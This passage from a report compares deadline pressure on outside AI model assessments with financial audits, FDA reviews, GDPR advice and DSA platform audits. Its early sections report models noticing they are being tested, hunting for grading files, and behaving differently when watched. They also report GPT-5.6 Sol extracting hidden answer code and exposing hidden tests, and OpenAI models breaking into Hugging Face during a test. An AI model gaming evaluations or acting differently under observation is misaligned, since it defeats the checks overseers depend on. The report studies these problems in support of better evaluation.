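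Better access to a model can replace some test runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors can estimate a model's performance more directly if they can see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. They don't have to wait for a rare answer to turn up. This probably helps most with short answers, because a long task can go wrong in too many ways to add up. Developers have a reason to be cautious about sharing these probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design.

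### When the runs don't represent real use

The number of runs predicts the chance of finding a rare failure only if the runs are independent and representative of how people will use the model. Tests often meet neither condition. Suppose a failure occurs every time in 1 of every 1,000 kinds of situation and never in the others. An assessor that runs 100 situations 30 times each has 3,000 runs, but only 100 chances to hit the right situation. Its chance of finding the failure is about 10%, compared with about 95% if it chose a situation independently for each run. Short deadlines encourage this repetition because rerunning a scenario is much quicker than writing a new one.

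A model that recognises tests breaks the second assumption. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by the head of Apollo Research (Hobbhahn, 2025), puts the rate of test awareness at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models. Models searched for the files that would grade them and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it, which suggests that models behave differently because they notice they are being tested.

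METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks fairly easily. A model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. The scenarios that give it the best opportunity to misbehave are often the most contrived, so it may recognise exactly those. If it recognises all of them and behaves well, the chance of detecting a failure is zero however many runs are done, and the 3/*n* bound describes only how the model behaves in tests. If it instead recognised a random fifth of its runs as tests and behaved well in those, 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 2,400, and the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure would fall only from 95% to 91%.

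Assessors can rewrite scenarios to look more natural, so that the model is less likely to suspect a test. They can also check for suspicion by comparing the model's behavior on versions that differ only in their test-like features, and by reading its reasoning. These steps take time, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo, METR and the US government's testers lack the time and access to test models rigorously. Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors also need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

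### More time would not have fixed everything

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with better access than most outside testers get. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it added code to intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

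METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40. Excluding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

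METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so with more time it could have rewritten tasks, closed loopholes and run them again. It didn't say how long it had, but a short window may have been part of the problem. More runs alone would have narrowed the range around each estimate without settling which estimate was right. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared.

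Assessors also need harder tests, which they can rarely build during a testing window. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Assessors normally do this preparation between engagements. In a rush, engagements follow each other with little time between them, so even an assessor with reasonable time for each client may be using tests that are too easy for the newest models.

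### The case for testing earlier

Marius Hobbhahn argues that a test just before release comes too late, however long it lasts. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted, because a capable model with bad goals could cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Developers also use new models internally before selling them. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using a similarly capable model 60 days earlier.

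The argument is strongest for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. But most potential attackers still get access at release, so it makes sense to test the safeguards against customer misuse shortly before then.

Several organisations have proposed ways to start earlier. UK AISI describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it passes the previous best model during training or when the developer gives it new tools. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a report on one model at its release for judging the risk from models with bad goals. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs, with access to sensitive material, and publish only their conclusion. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely, though it runs that process itself.

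METR has also tried to make one assessment stay valid for longer. From its results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too low to pose the dangers it was considering. Such a projection can cover models that don't exist yet, provided that progress doesn't suddenly speed up. It is hard to tell whether this one held, because GPT-5.6 Sol came two months after that date, METR measured it on a newer set of tasks, and the estimates ran from 11 hours to more than 270.

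Testing earlier can mean testing a checkpoint that differs a lot from the model customers eventually get. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even within 20 working days. Apollo acknowledges that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that outside specialists can add expertise if they work across many developers, which would require such reviews to become normal practice.

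Earlier testing would leave assessors with less to do in the final window, because they could fix their tools and learn how the model tends to behave well before the launch. They would still have to retest the final version, and during a rush each extra round of testing uses assessors' hours that another developer may need for its own final test.

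## What deadlines have done to financial audits and drug reviews

Nobody has measured how deadlines affect the quality of AI assessments. Financial auditors have worked to legal deadlines for decades, and in 2004 US law gave them about a year to learn and carry out a new kind of audit.

### The first year of section 404

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, a public company's managers must report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work, and an outside auditor must give investors its own opinion. A control is any procedure that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also record it. If the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a gap that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts, it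 gives an adverse opinion.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms. The PCAOB set out the rules for the new audit in Auditing Standard No. 2. The dates below come from PCAOB testimony and the PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issues rules for companies |
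| March 2004 | The PCAOB issues Auditing Standard No. 2 |
| 23 June 2004 | PCAOB staff answer 26 questions about the standard |
| 6 October 2004 | Staff publish more answers |
| 15 November 2004 | The rules start to apply to larger companies whose financial year ends on or after this date |
| 22 November 2004 and 21 January 2005 | Staff publish more answers |
| 16 March 2005 | Reports fall due for larger companies with a December year-end |
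| 16 May 2005 | The PCAOB explains how to do the audits more efficiently |

The most complete guidance came two months after most of the larger companies had to file. In the PCAOB's *Panel on Sarbanes-Oxley Act Compliance*, a board member recalled often hearing that the first year was hard because new guidance kept appearing. He saw this as a "damned-if-you-do, damned-if-you-don't" problem. Auditors have to guess if the regulator stays silent, but they may have to redo work if it answers late.

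The clients were late too. US law had required public companies to maintain internal controls since 1977, but many had neglected them and first documented them in 2004. Managers then finished their own assessments later than planned, which left less time for the audit. Auditors often had to plan their work before the company had a stable set of controls to examine. Audit firms also had too few staff who had tested controls before.

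PCAOB inspectors later reviewed parts of a limited selection of these audits. They found auditors had done too much of some work and too little of other work, often on the same engagement. Most auditors in the selection ran the control audit separately from the ordinary audit of the accounts, although the standard encouraged them to combine the two. Most also tested low-risk areas as intensively as high-risk ones. Some duplicated checks by the company's own staff, partly because they feared waiting for the staff to finish would make them miss the deadline.

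The omissions were more serious. When auditors found a faulty control, they were supposed to check whether another control made up for it. Companies and auditors often looked for such a backup only after the year had ended, and some auditors then accepted management's word that it worked instead of testing it. Some tested too few controls over the disclosures in the financial statements, where the PCAOB saw a relatively high risk of fraud or error. Others asked staff too few probing questions to notice that a control was missing. In a significant number of cases, auditors who found an error in the accounts didn't revise their view of where the controls were risky.

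Most of these omissions lower the chance of finding a problem. But an auditor that accepts an untested backup control has already found a problem and uses the control as a reason not to report it. This is tempting on a tight schedule because the alternative is more testing or an adverse opinion days before the filing date.

Even so, Accounting Today's *PCAOB* reported that auditors found ineffective controls at more than one in eight companies in the first round. Some of those findings may have been false alarms. The PCAOB had heard anecdotal claims that some auditors judged faults more harshly than the standard required. That would be a natural way for auditors to protect themselves when they were unsure of a new rule and knew that inspectors were coming.

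The PCAOB's report is the closest thing to a case study of an assessment rush, but it gives no counts or error rates, and its inspectors concentrated on high-risk areas. It also can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of inexperience, because every audit it covers was both hurried and new. The clearest sign of the deadline's effect is the failure to combine the two audits, which the PCAOB attributed largely to "externally imposed timing constraints". Auditors worried that they would finish testing controls too late to use the results in the rest of the audit.

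### After the rush

By October 2006 most large companies were entering their third year under section 404. In *Auditor Oversight, Corporate Boards and the Benefit for our Capital Markets*, the PCAOB's chairman said that almost every chief executive he had met thought the controls had made the company better, but almost all of them also thought the added cost had so far exceeded the added benefit. He wanted a standard that let auditors concentrate on the main risks and do less at simpler companies.

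Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced No. 2 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The PCAOB then inspected parts of about 250 control audits by the eight largest US firms. *PCAOB Finds Mixed Results in Review of First Year of Internal Control* (Hamilton, 2009) reports that auditors had generally moved their effort towards the riskier areas, but some teams still applied parts of the standard badly. The firms had by then been doing control audits for three years, so time and practice had not removed every fault, although the new standard had also brought a period of transition.

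The share of adverse opinions fell after the first round, although Accounting Today had expected it to rise once thousands of smaller companies came under the rules. This is partly because Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010, so they never had to get an auditor's opinion on their controls. Among the companies that stayed under the rules, the share may have fallen because controls improved or because auditors were finding fewer of the faults.

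Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness in the first year and auditors report 65% of them, issuing 130 adverse opinions. A few years later, auditors issue only 80. If they still catch 65%, about 123 companies now have a weakness, and 43 of the 920 clean opinions are wrong. If controls haven't improved, 200 companies still have a weakness, auditors now catch only 40% of them, and 120 of the 920 clean opinions are wrong. Investors see 80 adverse opinions in both cases, but a clean opinion is nearly three times as likely to be wrong in the second.

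One way to tell the two cases apart is to check what share of companies that correct their accounts had earlier received a clean opinion on their controls. If audits have weakened, that share should rise. The test isn't perfect, because a weak auditor may also miss the errors that would have led to a correction.

The number of reported weaknesses can also change without any change in controls or effort. In its 2005 report, the PCAOB told auditors that a warning sign such as a correction to past accounts was not automatically a material weakness, and reminded them that the audit was not a search for lesser faults. An auditor who had been too strict would then be right to report fewer weaknesses. Better controls probably explain some of the fall, given how much companies repaired in 2004 and what their chief executives said about the results. But the inspections under the new standard suggest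 that better controls don't explain all of it.

### When many clients share a year-end

Most large companies close their books on 31 December, so auditors have a rush every winter. Researchers can compare audits done during that rush with audits done at other times. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts.

A common sign of a weak audit is abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as an estimate of how much customers owe but won't pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's accruals from facts such as its sales and assets, and call the unexplained remainder abnormal. A large remainder may mean that managers skewed their estimates in their own favor and the auditor let them, or that the company had an unusual year.

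López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, compared companies that had a December year-end with those that didn't, using 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009. They also measured how compressed each auditor's workload was. If an audit office earns $10 million a year and $8 million of it comes from clients with a December year-end, those clients get a score of 0.8. Companies with a December year-end had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat certain earnings targets, which can also be a sign of convenient estimates. Both patterns were stronger where the auditor's workload was more compressed.

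However, companies choose their year-ends, and the choice often varies with industry. Many retailers close their books after the holiday season. A difference between December companies and the rest may therefore come partly from their industries. The link with compression is harder to explain by industry, but fees are an imperfect measure of work because they also depend on competition and on what a client will pay.

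An office can also be overstretched when its clients' filing deadlines fall close together, regardless of when their financial years end. Audit quality is lower in such offices, after controlling for other limits on staff and for lasting differences between offices. The second control is needed because a weak office might happen to attract clients with similar deadlines. Even with these controls, the clients that file close to the deadline may be the ones with messy accounts.

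South Korea has better data because its law requires audit firms to disclose the dates of their fieldwork (done on the client's premises after the year-end) and the hours worked by staff of each rank. *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, by Heo, Kwon and Tan, uses these records for 1,016 audits of 2014 accounts. It counts a date as busy if more than 20% of a firm's clients had fieldwork under way that day, and an audit as busy if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell within the firm's busy season.

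| | Busy-season audits | Other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | 671 | 345 |
| Average days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Average hours by senior auditors after the year-end | 305 | 329 |
| Audits with a misstatement | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Heo and colleagues identified misstatements from companies' later corrections to their accounts. After adjusting for differences such as client size and debt, they found that the odds of a misstatement were about 19% higher for busy-season audits, and that abnormal accruals were about 16% larger. Busy-season clients and other clients were similar on nearly every measure of risk, which makes it less likely that the results arose because riskier companies were audited during the busy season.

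In the busy season, firms sent about the same number of people to each client but for fewer days. Senior auditors (those with more than three years of experience) spent less time on each client, after Heo and colleagues adjusted for the client's size. They were also tired, working an estimated 12.4 hours a day. Quality fell less on audits where seniors did a larger share of the work, and where the firm had completed more of it before the year-end. But firms did not do more early work for their busy-season clients, even though the busy season comes at the same time every year.

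However, when Heo and colleagues counted only corrections of material errors, those big enough to matter to investors, they no longer found a difference between the groups. They suggest that the smaller number of cases made a difference harder to detect, or that auditors let minor errors through but still catch serious ones. The second explanation would be good news, since assessment quality as used here concerns serious problems. Companies may also have labelled some material errors as immaterial, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

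### Moving the filing date forward

Starting in 2003, the SEC shortened the deadline for larger companies' annual reports from 90 days after the year-end to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. This rule change makes a better natural experiment than the yearly busy season because the companies didn't choose it.

Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell after the deadline change, but only at companies where the new date shortened the time between the year-end and the auditor's report. Companies that had always finished early showed no drop, which makes a general trend in accounting a less likely cause. The effect was stronger at the smaller of the affected companies, and stronger for the first change than for the second. Auditors and clients may have learned from the first change, though the second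 also applied to a different set of companies.

Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said time pressure made it hard to obtain and check complicated valuations, such as those of derivatives and pensions, and to settle corrections with the client. Difficulty checking valuations makes problems harder to find. Even when the auditor finds a problem, it may not be reported, because a client can hold out until the auditor must concede a point or miss the deadline.

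Earnings quality depends on the client's accountants as well as the auditor, and the new dates gave both less time. Worse accounts could therefore come from hurried bookkeeping that an equally good auditor didn't fully catch. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* dates misstatements by the year they began and shows that they became more likely to begin just after the deadlines moved earlier. This ties the errors closely to the change, but it also doesn't show who was at fault.

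The earlier dates also affected companies that the rules did not cover. Smaller companies kept their old deadline and did not yet need a control audit, but many of them used the same auditors as larger ones. *Unexpected Consequences* compares small companies whose auditor had many of the newly regulated clients with small companies whose auditor had few. After the rules took effect, the first group waited longer for their audits. Xu (2020), in *Costs All Around*, concludes that busy audit offices had favoured some clients over others. Because these small companies faced no new rule, their delays are good evidence that the auditors were short of staff. The delays do not show that the audits were worse, since a late audit can still be thorough.

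Researchers disagree about whether the larger companies filed late more often. *The Office Effects of Audit Time Pressure*, a conference paper, links pressure on an audit office to longer delays, more late filing and lower quality. But Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2011), in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness*, found no change in how often companies filed late after their deadlines tightened. The new deadlines may have been easy to meet. But earnings quality also dropped, so auditors may instead have met them by doing less work, as we would expect from the worked example of the 120 certificates when lateness has serious consequences and thin work is hard to detect.

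### What auditors say about their own hours

More than half of the auditors in a 2013 survey thought audit quality started to fall when they worked more than 60 hours a week, while 29% thought the number of hours made no difference. The survey, reported in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), covered 776 current and former auditors, most of them from the four largest firms. They worked an average of 65 hours a week in their last busy season, and 80 in the worst weeks.

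Of the current auditors who described examples in their own words, 86% said heavy workloads lowered quality. One junior auditor's team had trouble getting the documents for a sample of transactions, so it drew a new sample, hoping its documents would come faster. Replacing the sample is a serious fault because transactions with missing paperwork are the ones most likely to be wrong. A more senior auditor said the question at the end of an audit had changed from whether something worked to how to document that it did. Another remembered managers and partners who "would sign off on just about anything" near the end of an audit.

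These accounts help show how pressure leads to bad work, both in finding problems and in reporting them, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Persellin and colleagues emailed the survey to 6,123 accounting graduates of three universities, and 22% completed it. People unhappy about their hours may have been more likely to answer. The 60-hour threshold is also an opinion, since nobody compared it with the errors these auditors made.

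Persellin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which auditors with heavy workloads still tended to choose face-to-face review, which is more thorough, when the risk of a misstatement was high. This fits the Korean result on material errors and suggests that experienced auditors still take care with the riskiest parts of a job if they know which those are.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

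The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1992 the companies have paid it fees, and in return it has promised to decide by set deadlines. By 2008 the target was to decide on 90% of applications within ten months.

That year Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were less safe. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. One such drug was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

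According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA quickly objected that it couldn't reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter rechecked the data and admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures.

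| | Approved just before a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

After the correction, drugs approved just before a deadline were about three times as likely to have a severe problem, down from nearly five times. The percentages are based on very few drugs with severe problems, roughly 13 in one group and 11 in the other. If five of those 13 belonged in the other group, the figures would be about 10% and 7%. The two sides also seem to have used different definitions, because 88 of 314 drugs is not the vast majority.

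The most obvious alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Drugs with worrying side effects would then be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if reviewers never hurried. Comparing drugs approved close to their deadline with ones approved well after it would help test this, since the late ones were presumably at least as difficult.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data covering a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Using records of the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of a review, when the agency decides on warnings and on how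 to manage a drug's risks. They also pointed out that an agency might accept a weaker decision to save time because a missed deadline is immediately visible and may cost it money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and appears years later.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reanalysed that later work in *Time Enough for Safety*. After they corrected errors in the data and added factors they thought the original had left out, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the result, but Carpenter was also defending his own earlier finding. Given this dispute, the drug studies only weakly support the idea that deadlines lower quality. If the effect is real, it arose even at a public agency that companies can't replace with a more lenient one.

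### What carries over to AI

Auditors in 2004 had several advantages that most AI assessors lack. Accounting rules were settled, and although the control audit was new, many auditors had files from earlier audits of the same client, so they knew where to look. An assessor that arrives at a developer in December 2026 under the White House accord may have no such files and, like the auditors in 2004, may have to start before the guidance is complete.

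The first year of section 404 is therefore a closer match for the coming AI deadlines than the yearly busy season, which auditors can prepare for, but it provides less precise evidence. The Korean figures come from experienced firms doing familiar work, so the drop in quality could well be larger when both the assessor and the method are new. But AI assessors can leave some tests running overnight, and those with no legal duty to report can decline to give an opinion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.

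The Korean finding about early work supports testing a model before its final weeks. However, the PCAOB has questioned whether auditors can safely carry results from earlier in the year forward to the year-end, and early results on an unfinished model may similarly not hold for the finished one.

AI assessment also has no equivalent of corrected accounts, from which researchers can learn years later that an auditor missed something. The nearest substitute would be a record of serious faults that users or developers find after release, matched to the assessments that should have caught them. If developers also disclosed the dates of each assessment and the hours spent on it, as Korean law requires for audits, researchers could directly compare hurried assessments with unhurried ones.

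## Inexperienced assessors who enter during a rush

The auditors who first tested company controls in 2004 had at least trained as auditors. A sudden rise in demand for assessments also attracts people and firms with much less relevant experience.

Inexperienced assessors enter during a rush because a shortage makes the work lucrative. Experienced assessors are fully booked, so clients who are still looking will pay more or hire someone they don't know. In most trades, beginners have to charge less than experts because customers can see the difference, but buyers of AI assessments mostly can't. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he feels bad for clients because an impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether someone has ever done this work. Brown sells assessments himself and would gain if buyers could tell firms apart.

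A legal deadline gives the buyer even less reason to look for skill. Suppose a late report would cost a company $500,000 in lost sales. An experienced assessor can't start until after the deadline, while a beginner offers to finish on time for $50,000. As long as the beginner's report meets the legal requirement, hiring the beginner saves the company $450,000, however little the beginner finds.

A new firm may have excellent technical staff but no record for a client to check, and often no second team to review its drafts. An established accounting or cybersecurity firm that is new to AI assessment has reviewers and independence rules but may not know how AI models fail. Inexperience is hardest to notice when a well-known firm's senior people win the contract and its junior staff do most of the work, because the client sees the same name on the report either way. In the Korean audit records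 studied by Heo and colleagues, quality fell less in the busy season where seniors did a larger share of the work, which suggests that junior staffing matters. Accreditation could screen out some weak new firms, but it would do little about junior staffing unless the accreditor also looked at who worked on each job.

### Advisers before the GDPR

From 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of privacy law. Outside Germany, European law had never required this.

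Soon after the European Parliament passed the GDPR, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimated that Europe would need at least 28,000 data protection officers. It later put the number at up to 75,000 worldwide. About a year after the deadline, the IAPP counted 376,306 organisations that had registered an officer in just 12 of the 28 member states, and estimated 500,000 for Europe as a whole. The later figures count organisations, and one officer can serve several, so the shortage of officers was smaller than the gap between the figures suggests. Even so, training planned around the early forecasts would probably have produced too few officers. The registrations don't show how many of the officers were experts.

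Consultants rushed in to help companies comply with GDPR. Shortly before the deadline, Digiday's *GDPR scrambling has spawned a swell of data protection ‘charlatans’* described a "cottage industry" of experts and reported worries that some were giving bad advice. Any GDPR compliance certificate a company bought then had no legal standing, because regulators did not approve the first official certification schemes until 2022.

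The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, spent part of 2017 correcting false claims about the GDPR. In *Consent is not the ‘silver bullet’ for GDPR compliance* (2017), she wrote that organisations trying to comply could feel like "rabbits in the headlights". Ropes & Gray's *ICO goes myth busting* (2017) lists her examples of false claims, including that dentists could no longer ring patients about appointments and that companies had to report every data breach. According to Decision Marketing's *Denham acts to allay fears over GDPR D-Day apocalypse*, she also attacked companies that used scare tactics to sell "off the shelf" solutions.

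The evidence about the quality of this advice is anecdotal. Denham was well placed to know that false claims were circulating, but her warnings don't show how common bad advice was, or whether newcomers gave more of it than established law firms. Most of these consultants were also advisers, not independent assessors. Bad advice mainly hurts the client who paid for it, whereas a bad assessment misleads other people who rely on the report. The GDPR example therefore shows how fast newcomers can appear before a deadline, but provides little evidence of how well they would assess anything.

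### The first audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides better evidence. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the Act's rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Like AI audits, these audits cover new obligations and software that changes constantly. They will also soon cover ChatGPT, which the EU has designated as a very large search engine. It is the first AI assistant to be designated, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

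Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and the specialist firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Most of the auditors were therefore established firms doing a new kind of work.

The auditors' biggest difficulty was deciding what to check against. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "promptly" and to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content, without giving numbers, and the EU's detailed audit rules left the criteria to the auditors. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the legal text as its criteria and added any definitions that Facebook's owner, Meta, had written. For one rule on handling complaints,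 Meta had defined "timely" as 72 hours. EY's contract stated that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

A client's definition can make a problem impossible to find. The Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's audits relied on the age users had stated. A 12-year-old who had entered an adult's age would count as an adult, and an auditor using that definition wouldn't find a fault however long it looked. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that even when platforms supplied benchmarks, many were ambiguous or hard to test.

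The auditors also did little testing of their own. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, read all 19 reports and found that most relied heavily on the platforms' existing processes and internal documents. Holznagel gives an example of what this can miss. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling, an option platforms must offer, but EY didn't mention the problem. All three accounting firms also stated that they gave no opinion on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms, although under the Act auditors should be able to examine them.

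Solarova and colleagues compared four reports in more detail. EY passed YouTube, writing that it sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy" but giving no method or figures. KPMG admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence to confirm that TikTok's recommendations had responded properly to users' choices throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. If auditors who admit the limits of their tests reach worse conclusions than those who make vague claims, clients will prefer the vague ones. But four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may describe methods that the public ones leave out.

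### How often the auditors objected

For each obligation, an auditor can reach a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion, or decline to conclude. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits, excluding obligations on which the auditors reached no conclusion.

| Conclusion on an obligation | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
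|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Zornetta's table for the first round lists a total of about 1,300 applicable obligations, and auditors reached no conclusion on 110 of them, or 8%. The European Commission was already investigating nearly half of these 110. An industry group that includes the three accounting firms had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this advice in the Act and points out that an audit would be most useful for these obligations.

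Even the number of negative conclusions in the 19 reports is uncertain. Zornetta lists 11 platforms with no obligation marked "not compliant", while KPMG, reading the same reports, found that only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions. Zornetta also has a "partly compliant" category, which may explain much of the difference. This disagreement makes it hard to compare auditors.

Inexperience doesn't explain all of this caution. FTI was as new to these audits as the accounting firms, yet it ignored the industry group's advice and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed its risks to society. Albert thinks the others feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. However, FTI's finding that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings.

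### What changed in later rounds

Negative conclusions became rarer in the second round, as they did after the first section 404 audits, and the same two explanations are possible. Platforms had fixed some faults, such as gaps in their transparency reports. But the second round also included platforms that were new to the audits, and KPMG was assessing a market in which it sells audits. Auditors still found problems, and 43% of the reports were negative on one rule, about promptly notifying people of decisions on content they had reported.

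X's first two audits show how much the result can depend on the auditor. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on managing risks, then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation, and its report (X, 2025) has 86 pages, compared with 350 for FTI's. Zornetta counted nine obligations marked "not compliant" in the first audit, and KPMG found no negative conclusions on individual obligations in the second. X may have fixed some of the nine, but the negative conclusions on risk management disappeared because BDO gave no conclusions on it.

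Wikipedia's results, by contrast, got worse under the same auditor. Holistic AI found no breaches in the first round, but in the second, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform, at 23%. Wikipedia's compliance may have declined, or Holistic AI may have learned where to look, in which case the clean result in the first year was partly due to inexperience. KPMG's method may also exaggerate the change, because it counted a negative conclusion on a whole article of the Act as negative for every obligation in that article.

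Auditors now have clearer criteria for at least one topic. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies compare themselves with these guidelines in the third round. FTI, which now audits Pornhub, rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some third-round reports had not appeared by 1 December 2026.

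### Credentials for AI assessors

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that covers topics including who is responsible for an AI system and how the company handles its risks. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. Accreditation bodies can check new certifiers against these requirements. But a certificate for a management system doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

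The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and about 12,500 people working in it. Individual assessors could get certificates for competence in AI assurance, but the quality of these certificates was hard to determine, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation body issued any of them.

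People in the field disagree about what to do first. Brown would start by accrediting firms, so clients could tell which were qualified. The UK government thinks the market is too young for that and wants to start with individuals, through a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need. It hopes professional certification or registration will follow, perhaps starting with auditors because their work is relatively mature, but thinks it is too early to make this a regulated profession.

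Certifying the methods themselves is a third option, but the government warns that this could suggest agreement where there is none. Certification could also be slow. Under an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. If an AI assessor had to wait that long, its method could be out of date by the time it was approved.

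Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each or on who should certify them. Groves and colleagues suggest separate qualifications for different specialisms, which seems sensible because some parts of the field are more mature than others. An examiner could already test whether someone can check a company's records against a written policy. An exam on testing AI agents would be much harder to write because, according to Brown, assessors still can't test agents in a repeatable way.

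Qualifications also won't solve the problem of undefined criteria, which the DSA auditors faced. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that on every job she has to work out with the client what "good" means. This can produce a better test than a generic standard would, since the client knows how people will use its product. During a rush, though, an inexperienced assessor may find it hard to resist a client who proposes a definition that is easy to meet.

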